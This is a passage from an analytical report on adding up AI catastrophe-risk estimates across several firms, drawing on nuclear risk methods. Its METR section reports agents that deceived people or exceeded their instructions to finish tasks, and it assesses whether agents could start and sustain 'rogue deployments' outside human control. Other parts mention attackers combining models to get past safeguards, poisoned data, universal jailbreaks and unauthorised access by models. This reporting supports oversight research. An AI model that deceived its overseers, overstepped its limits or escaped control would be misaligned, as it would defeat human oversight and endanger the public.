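The method also works for unequal models. Suppose only two firms have models. Firm A's model alone would raise the risk from 0.2 to 1.0 per cent, and firm B's weaker model alone would raise it from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. With both available, the risk is 1.0 per cent because attackers choose the better model.

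| Order of release | Increase from A | Increase from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.8 points | 0 |
| B, then A | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

The shares sum to 0.8 points. Firm B gets a share even though removing its model today would change nothing. This seems reasonable because B's model would matter if A's were not there.

The analyst must know the joint risk before using the Shapley value to divide it, so the Shapley value cannot produce the total. The calculation requires the risk under every combination of available models, including none, which means 32 combinations for five firms with different models and 1,024 for ten. Jackson and colleagues mention Shapley values only as a way to check whether the most important variables in a risk model stay the same when the experts' estimates change.

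The shares also depend on which companies the analyst counts as separate. If a sixth company released an equivalent model, each share would fall from 0.16 to about 0.13 points, even though the first five had done nothing to make their models safer. If one of the original five instead split into two companies with a model each, their combined share would be about 0.27 points. A falling share would therefore be poor evidence that a company had become safer, though a regulator might still find the Shapley value a fair way to divide responsibility, for example in setting insurance contributions.

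Attackers may also combine models, which reverses the errors. A capable model with strict safeguards might help with the harmless-looking parts of a plan, while a weaker model without safeguards helps with the parts the first one refuses. Suppose the risk stays at 0.2 per cent with either model alone but rises to 1.0 per cent with both. Each firm adds nothing when measured alone, but adds 0.8 points when measured against a world that already has the other model, for a sum of 1.6. The joint increase is again 0.8 points, and the Shapley value gives each firm 0.4.

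In this case the stand-alone contributions sum to zero, so their sum is no longer an upper limit on the joint increase. The limits at the start of this section apply to the probabilities of events, so they would hold here if each firm estimated the probability of a successful attack in which someone used its model. They do not hold for increases measured one model at a time, so even accurate tests of single models cannot rule out a dangerous combination.

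### Accidents inside separate companies

Accident risks come closer to being addable. Suppose an AI system working inside a company escapes its operators' control and causes the reference event. The event clearly originated at that company. Preventing the accident would not shift it to a competitor, whereas a determined attacker who is blocked might switch to a competitor's model. Each company's contribution is therefore much the same whether or not its rivals' models exist, so it makes sense to add the contributions.

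The risks are still not independent. In *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied how much this matters for two nearly identical nuclear reactors on one site. The Commission had previously assessed reactors one at a time. Each reactor had about a 0.0125 per cent risk of core damage per year of operation. The risk of damage to both cores at once was about 0.0013 per cent, roughly 800 times what it would be if the two risks were independent.

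The sum of the two reactors' risks is 0.025 per cent. After subtracting the overlap, the chance of damage to at least one core is 0.0237 per cent, only about 5 per cent lower. The links between the reactors greatly affect the chance of a double accident but barely change the chance of at least one accident.

That result is an average over many kinds of accident. In the larger earthquakes, the chance of damage to both cores was between 75 and 100 per cent of the chance of damage to a single one, so adding the two cores' risks would give almost twice the true figure. Earthquakes accounted for more than half of the risk of a double accident. AI companies might similarly have mostly separate accidents in ordinary times but simultaneous ones after something that affects them all, such as a sudden jump in what their models can do.

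Cooper and Kuritzky looked for eight categories of dependence between reactors, including events that affect the whole site, shared resources, identical components, common staff practices and accidents that spread from one reactor to the other. Most of these have counterparts in AI. Companies use similar training methods, which are a little like identical components, and may buy computing power or safety tests from the same suppliers. The incidents of unauthorised access by Anthropic's models all happened during tests built by one outside partner. If a partner like that also worked for rivals, a single configuration error could cause incidents at several companies.

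Shared methods can also reduce risk. Cooper and Kuritzky note that common training and procedures may help or harm, though specialists generally believe they help. If every AI company adopted the best available monitoring, each company's risk would fall, but the remaining accidents would be more likely to coincide because every company's monitoring would have the same gaps.

Insurers care about overlapping risks because many claims at once could bankrupt them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes the failure of a supplier that many firms depend on, an outside event that raises everyone's losses, and harm from interactions between AI systems. Its examples of weaknesses that could affect the whole industry include poisoned training data, jailbreaks that work on every model, and malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. The analyst should estimate the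 risk from any of these for the whole industry and leave it out of the individual firms' figures.

Blind spots are harder to find because the companies do not know about them. Some evidence comes from studies of AI models' errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses earlier research suggesting that organisations that use the same model, or models trained on the same data, are more likely to fail the same people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The suggested causes are overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture.

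These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are. The study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All the models faced the same outcomes, so some correlation was inevitable. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular blind spot. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one already expects, for example because some questions are hard for everyone. Tending to miss the same forecasting questions is also only indirect evidence that the companies' safety measures would fail together.

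An analyst can at least test how much a shared cause would matter. Suppose a fifth of each firm's 1 per cent risk comes from causes that would strike all five firms at once. The total is then about:

0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.2 per cent

Allowing for separate accidents that happen to fall in the same year lowers this to 4.1 per cent, which is again close to the sum. But the chance of five disasters in one year is at least 0.2 per cent, compared with one in ten billion if the risks were independent.

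The fraction of one fifth is a guess, but nuclear analysts have to make similar ones. Cooper and Kuritzky had little data on failures that affect both reactors, so for most of them they used a standard value of 0.2 for the chance that a failure in one reactor would also occur in the other. They used 1.0 for some components and most earthquake damage. They deliberately chose high values to avoid underestimating double accidents. This approach may not suit an analyst estimating the chance of at least one accident, because overestimating the overlap makes that total too low.

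A complete analysis of the links would be a large project. Five firms can have accidents in 31 combinations, from one firm alone to all five, and the number roughly doubles with each extra firm. In a companion paper, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two reactors with the pools that store their used fuel. They had limited time and resources, so they analysed one illustrative earthquake scenario as a proof of concept instead of calculating the risk for the whole site. Jackson and colleagues argue that modelling every link in an AI risk model can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. For accidents, where moderate overlap changes the total so little, it seems better to report the limits and spend the effort on each firm's own estimate.

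### Why best guesses do not add

Firms' best guesses are often medians (middle values), and adding medians can make the total far too low, as the pathway example showed. If a firm also gives a range, an analyst can calculate the size of the error.

Suppose a firm's best guess is a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and it is 90 per cent sure that the true figure is between 0.01 and 1 per cent. A lognormal distribution is a natural choice for such an estimate, because it treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equally likely. Its mean is:

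mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ measures the width of the distribution. For this range it is ln(10) ÷ 1.645, or about 1.4, so the mean is about 0.27 per cent. The mean is well above the median because a median that is ten times too low understates the risk by 0.9 percentage points, while one that is ten times too high overstates it by only 0.09.

If five firms all have this estimate, their medians sum to 0.5 per cent and their means to 1.3 per cent. The sum of the means is the expected number of disasters per year (0.013), however the firms' errors are related. The sum of the medians is the median of the total only in special cases, such as when all five estimates are too high or too low by the same factor. If the errors are independent, the median total is about 0.9 per cent, because at least one firm's risk is likely to be much higher than its median estimate.

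The mean also depends on how uncertain the firm is. If the range widened to between 0.003 and 3 per cent, the best guess would still be 0.1 per cent, but the mean would rise to about 0.9. Anthropic said it raised its misalignment rating in August because it had become less certain. That makes sense for a figure that others will add, because greater uncertainty can increase a firm's contribution to the expected total even if its best guess stays the same.

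But the mean depends heavily on the upper end of the range, where experts usually know least, so an analyst should publish the median and the range alongside the mean. If a firm gives only a best guess, the analyst has to ask for the range or assume one, and should tell readers which.

Mixing different kinds of estimate can also distort comparisons between firms. The IAEA allows analysts to add a mean to a deliberately cautious estimate if they explain what the result means, but warns that the cautious figure can dominate the result. Suppose all five firms have the distribution above, but one reports its upper end of 1 per cent and the others report their medians of 0.1 per cent. The sum is 1.4 per cent, close to the correct 1.3, but the firm that reported its upper end appears to account for over 70 per cent of the risk when its true share is 20 per cent.

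### A procedure for the total

The analyst should begin by separating the risks according to how they arise, since no single formula suits all of them. Each estimate must concern the same reference event and year, and must be a mean. The rules are then:

| Type of risk | How to combine it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse where one model can replace another | Estimate the risk once with all firms' models available and once with none | The joint increase, or a range from the largest stand-alone contribution to the sum |
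| Misuse that combines several models | Test and model the combinations directly | No upper limit from single-model estimates |
| Accidents inside one company | Add the firms' means | A range from the largest mean to the sum |
| A cause that strikes many firms | Estimate it once for the industry | Its probability, with the chance of several disasters at once |

The range in the first row assumes that extra models never reduce the risk, for example by helping defenders, and that attackers gain nothing by combining models. If either assumption is doubtful, the analyst should say so beside the figure. Shapley values can be used afterwards to divide the joint increase among the firms, if needed.

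Suppose five firms each add 0.8 points of misuse risk when measured alone, and each has a mean accident risk of 0.27 per cent. Without evidence about overlap, the joint increase from misuse is between 0.8 and 4 points, and the total accident risk is between 0.27 and 1.3 per cent. Together, misuse and accidents raise the probability of the reference event by between 0.8 and 5.3 points. If research showed that the five models were interchangeable for attackers, the increase from misuse would be 0.8 points, and the combined upper limit would fall to 2.1 points. Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from not knowing how attackers choose between models, so the analyst should look for evidence about that first.

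## Checking the estimates and deciding what they may be used for

The total in the last example, 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points, came from invented figures. If the figures were real, an analyst would have to determine how far to trust the total before anyone acted on it. Readers who can see the calculation can redo it by another method, vary its assumptions, and compare the result with recorded incidents. These checks can expose a bad estimate, but they can't prove an estimate correct, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

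### Repeating the estimate

Checking a risk estimate against a second method can reveal a large discrepancy, as it did for nuclear power. In the 1970s the Rasmussen Report, commissioned by the US government, broke reactor accidents down into their causes and put the chance of a serious one at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a 1981 study found that insurers' premiums implied a chance of about 1 in 400, fifty times as high. Researchers who reviewed the accident record in 1992 concluded that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

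The comparison was useful because the insurers had made their estimate independently and would lose money if it was too low. A second estimate from people who share the first team's data and assumptions is a much weaker check. This is a particular concern when AI models replace experts, as they did in most of SaferAI's cyber scenarios. Jackson and colleagues call this circular because the systems making the estimate have the same kind of architecture as those being assessed.

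A forecast for the whole industry can serve as a check on estimates for individual firms. Suppose pathway models for five firms gave a combined 4 per cent a year for an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths. Forecasters have put the risk of a human-caused outbreak on roughly that scale, with or without AI, at 0.2 to 0.3 per cent a year. The risk from AI can't exceed this total risk, so either the forecasts are far too low or the model estimates are far too high, perhaps because they count the same attackers five times. The comparison doesn't show which is wrong, but it gives the analyst a reason to check the models for overlap.

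### Finding the input that matters most

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and recalculating the result. The earlier invented example of biological attacks used 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.00002 chance of success without AI and a 0.0001 chance with it. Safeguards denied AI help to half the attempts, so the firm added 0.4 percentage points of risk. The table shows how that figure changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

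| Input | Range tried | Risk the firm adds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 to 200 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.00001 to 0.00004 | 0.45 to 0.3 |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.00005 to 0.0005 | 0.15 to 2.4 |
| Share of attempts denied help | 80% to 20% | 0.16 to 0.64 |

The chance of success with AI affects the result most, so a laboratory trial would improve this estimate more than better data on attempts would. However, the ranking of inputs depends on the range tried for each one. An analyst who is overconfident about an input will try too narrow a range and conclude that the input hardly matters.

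Changing one input at a time also does not show how far the result can move. The firm adds 0.01 points if every input takes its most favourable value in the table and 7.5 points if every input takes its least favourable. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are scarce, conclusions can shift this way across plausible assumptions.

They also suggest testing whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. A stable order shows that the risk model is coherent, though the model can still be wrong. When totaling risk across firms, the analyst should also treat the amount of overlap as an input, since it can matter more than any single firm's figure.

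### Comparing with recorded incidents

International guidance on risk assessment recommends comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones, but the records for AI are poor. Ziosi and colleagues describe the main public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, as voluntary and hard to combine. Entries often record that something happened but not what the AI system contributed. Participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues added that sources can differ widely on how much damage the same kind of attack did.

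An analyst can still test the early steps of a pathway, which happen more often than the catastrophe at its end. The invented example implies about 100 failed attempts a year. If intelligence agencies found only five and believed they detected half, the true number would be about ten, and the estimated risk would fall by a factor of ten. A government could check this much more easily than a company, because it has access to the intelligence reports.

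Comparisons with the past will also become harder. As attackers increasingly use AI unnoticed, new records of attacks made without it will become scarce. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then have to recruit people for trials to measure uplift.

Nobody can test the final probability against the records. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against past floods, and nuclear engineers could eventually check their estimates too, because many reactors run at once. A hundred reactors accumulate 1,000 reactor-years in a decade. In that decade, a risk of 1 in 400 per reactor-year gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one serious accident, while a risk of 1 in 20,000 gives a 5 per cent chance. The AI industry adds only one year to its record each year, and its models change long before the record is long enough to use. Waiting for catastrophes to provide the evidence would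 defeat the purpose of the estimates, which is to help prevent them.

Even after decades of experience, the nuclear industry hasn't settled how good its risk estimates are. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues mathematically that the standard figure for reactor accidents is too low, because the calculation generally leaves out events that both start an accident and destroy the systems meant to stop it. Engineers have no data on such events, so they know the direction of the error but not its size. The theft of an AI model could be a similar event, since the thieves would gain a dangerous tool and could run it without the developer's safeguards. An estimate that treats theft and the failure of safeguards as independent would therefore be too low.

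### What the workshop proposed instead

The 22 experts at the workshop, whose discussions Jackson and colleagues published in September 2026, did not agree on what standard of proof a risk model should meet, but they broadly agreed that the field should keep several models of the same risk. If models with different assumptions produce similar results, an analyst can have more confidence in them, and if the results differ, the analyst can trace the difference to a particular assumption.

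Two models can also rank firms in the same order but give different estimates of their risk. Suppose one model puts three firms' yearly risks at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5 per cent, and another puts them at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. The first set adds up to 2.3 per cent and the second to 0.55 per cent. The analyst could report the ranking with some confidence, but would have to give the total as a range.

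Weather forecasters combine several models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, a method called Bayesian model averaging. Jackson and colleagues see this method as a precedent for AI. Forecasters can calculate the weights because they can score their models every day. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to score models against, so an analyst would have to choose the weights by judgement. For that reason, it seems better to publish each model's answer alongside any average.

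Partial validation tests one component of a model against an experiment, such as the laboratory trial with novices. The forecasters' estimate of the success rate for novices with AI was about five times too high, so a pathway model that had used it would have needed correcting at that step, regardless of whether the other steps were accurate. The analyst should compare the model's prediction with the trial results before using those results to adjust the model, because a result used to adjust the model can't also count as a successful prediction.

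The participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. Modellers would then know what to revise when a much more capable AI model appeared or attackers adopted a new method. Most participants preferred revising after such changes to relying on a fixed timetable alone. SaferAI's cyber study shows why, since its setting for current models went out of date within a year.

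#### Who would see and maintain the models

A detailed risk model could help an attacker see which obstacle to work on. The workshop proposed tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main findings and trusted technical bodies see the scenarios and numbers. Participants thought sharing a model's structure would often be more useful than sharing its raw values. But outsiders need some values to add risks. As a reasonable compromise, each firm could publish its final probability, with the range, event and period, and show the steps behind it only to an auditor.

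Companies may hesitate to disclose a risk they can't yet fix, because they could face lawsuits or bad publicity. The workshop therefore recommended legal protection for good-faith disclosures. It also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects safety reports as a neutral third party because companies were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator.

Some workshop participants argued that AI developers should build at least the basic risk models, while outside evaluators check and extend them with independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit it. Participants also considered having a body like the IPCC, which assesses many independently built climate models, combine everyone's results. But governments can put pressure on the IPCC's consensus process, and its reports have historically understated the pace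 of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to prefer low figures.

### Who gains from a low estimate

A company that must keep its risk below a limit can reduce either the risk or the estimate. Reducing the estimate is usually cheaper, and the company can do it without lying. If the limit in the invented example were 0.3 percentage points, the firm's estimate of 0.4 would be too high, but it would fall to 0.28 if the firm assumed that its safeguards denied help to 65 per cent of attempts instead of 50. Nobody outside the firm could easily show that 65 was wrong.

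This kind of error is especially harmful to a total because all the firms have the same reason to err downwards. Random errors partly cancel when an analyst adds several firms' estimates, but if each firm reports half its true risk, the total is also half the true figure, however many firms there are.

Koessler and colleagues note that setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but gives it a stronger motive to find a low risk. They suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. A company could also have different people estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result. Each assessor would need to assume that the attackers had completed the earlier steps.

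An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to estimate carefully. American nuclear insurers formed a joint association that inspects reactors and can add surcharges for riskier sites. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that these surcharges correlate with the nuclear regulator's findings. However, the insurers carry only part of the risk. An AI insurer with a cap on its payouts would have little reason to estimate the risk of the largest disasters carefully.

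Specialists share the concern about incentives. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024. The project included researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 166 experts who took part came from government, business, universities and civil society. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), although many did not answer every question.

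| Statement, in short | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
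| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents wanted risk estimates to influence decisions even though they doubted the methods. Private-sector respondents were close to neutral (−0.08) on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while the others leaned in favour (0.70). Capability thresholds based on risk thresholds would be the easiest to convert into probabilities.

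The survey measures opinion and provides little evidence of how large the bias in companies' estimates is. None of its questions directly addressed whether thresholds are a good idea, so they may have encouraged people to accept thresholds. The answers also predate most of the current laws and frameworks.

### METR's assessment of four companies

Having the same outsider assess every company can reduce the problem of incentives. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the closest anyone has come to this. It examines the risk from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered only one company's argument.

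Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the unedited text of their reasoning. The companies provided private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was advancing. METR also ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, and examined incidents the companies had reported publicly or privately.

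METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

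On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

These conclusions don't include probabilities, and "plausibly" is no easier to convert than "low". A rogue deployment is also only the start of a pathway to the reference event:

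P(more than 50 deaths) = P(deployment starts) × P(it survives, if it starts) × P(more than 50 deaths, if it survives)

METR's evidence bears on the first two factors. An analyst would still have to estimate the third and put numbers on all of them.

The assessment solves several of the problems that make companies' own claims hard to compare. METR asked every company the same questions about the same month, and it assessed each company as a whole instead of one newly released model. It wrote a private report for each company, but its public conclusions cover the four together, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them. Outsiders therefore get a judgement about the group, but no ranking and no figures that can be added together.

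The companies could not veto the public report, but they decided which of their private information METR could disclose. Until they approved that information, they could also withdraw without anyone being told, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

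METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR could make the results much more useful for calculating total risk by giving a probability range for each factor, even if it published only the combined range for all the companies.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Supporters of numerical estimates often point to the Rasmussen Report, whose method became a model for other industries. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar system could work for AI, with developers estimating their risks, independent experts auditing the estimates, and regulators comparing the results with limits fixed beforehand. In SaferAI's cyber study, Barrett, Murray and colleagues offer their figures as a first attempt for others to criticise, noting that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their safety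 practices.

The history of the Rasmussen Report supports both sides. Because the report gave a number, later researchers could compare it with the insurers' conflicting figure and judge which was more accurate. If it had called the risk "very low", they would have had much less to check. But anyone who relied on its estimate of 1 in 20,000 in the meantime would have thought reactors were far safer than they were.

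Critics think the comparison with older industries is misleading. At the 2025 AI Action Summit, the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together AI companies, researchers and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD, participants noted that frontier AI keeps changing, has few recorded incidents and has too many uses for anyone to foresee all the risks. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed limits for it.

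That reply answers the objection about scarce data well, since more data may come with time, but it doesn't address the other two. A reactor of a given design can run for decades and has a fairly well-defined set of ways to fail, whereas developers replace AI models within months and people find new uses for each one. Carpenter and colleagues argue that ordinary probability methods break down when nobody can list the possible outcomes.

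Ziosi and colleagues caution that numerical scores may hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. The danger is greatest when a firm publishes a single figure such as "0.3 per cent", which readers can mistake for a measurement. Writing "between 0.01 and 3 per cent, mostly from expert judgement" shows them that the figure is an uncertain estimate.

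Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are more concerned with who decides how much risk is acceptable. They focus on military uses of AI and draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr believed that in a democracy, experts should only measure the risk, and society must decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have taken over that decision and use terms such as "safety case" loosely, which gives their products a "veneer of safety".

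This is an argument against letting companies set their own limits. It is compatible with using numbers, since Khlaaf and Myers West want AI systems in defence and critical infrastructure to meet the risk thresholds that already apply there. By the same argument, even a perfectly accurate total across firms would not show whether the public should tolerate that much risk.

Touzet and colleagues found that five older industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't easily offer such guarantees, because they train their models instead of designing each part and don't fully understand how the models work. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* goes further and argues that detailed safety rules would protect the public better than regulation based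 on optimistic probabilities.

Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and to inform decisions about releasing a model, but not as the sole basis for either. For example, an estimate above a limit could require the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically require it to cancel the release. Estimates could be given more weight if they became more reliable. Similarly, the survey respondents wanted risk thresholds to inform deployment but were neutral on a strict rule.

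The middle position seems right for now. But pathway models often give only a lower bound, so a high estimate from one is a stronger reason to delay a release than a low estimate is to go ahead.

### The accuracy each use needs

Jackson and colleagues argue that the same risk model can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Ranking firms is among the less demanding uses, because errors that affect every firm equally don't change the order. For example, if an analyst overestimates the number of terrorist groups by a factor of five, every firm's misuse risk will be too high by about the same factor.

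Errors that differ between firms are more serious. Suppose the best guesses for two firms are 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, and each could independently be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction (a 90 per cent range, with the lognormal distribution used earlier). The chance that the second firm is riskier is then only about 71 per cent. If most of the error is shared, and the independent part is no more than a factor of 1.8 either way, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. For ranking firms, using the same method and having similar access to each therefore matters more than getting the absolute figures right.

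Tracking change over time is similar, except that the method has to stay the same from year to year. A method that always gives a fifth of the true risk will still show when the risk has doubled. It will fail if the latest AI models get nearly full marks on the benchmarks it uses, since further progress will no longer affect the score. Changes in definitions also cause problems, as with Anthropic's ratings in February and August. When assessors have to change their method, they should estimate the previous year's risk with both the old method and the new one, so that readers can tell a change in the risk from a change in the measurement.

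Enforcing a limit on total risk is much harder because the absolute level matters. To show that the industry is below the limit, a regulator needs a credible upper bound that allows for missing scenarios, attackers who combine models, and firms that refuse to report. The regulator needs only a lower bound to show that the industry exceeds the limit, and a sound estimate for one very risky firm could provide it.

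How precise an estimate must be also depends on the limit it is compared with. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities in other industries that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The forecasters put the probability of a human-caused outbreak at 0.2 per cent a year. If AI companies accounted for a hundredth of that, their contribution would be 20 times the most lenient limit, and an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to show a breach. Governments might reasonably choose a looser limit for a whole industry than for a single activity, and the estimate would have to be more precise if it were closer to that limit.
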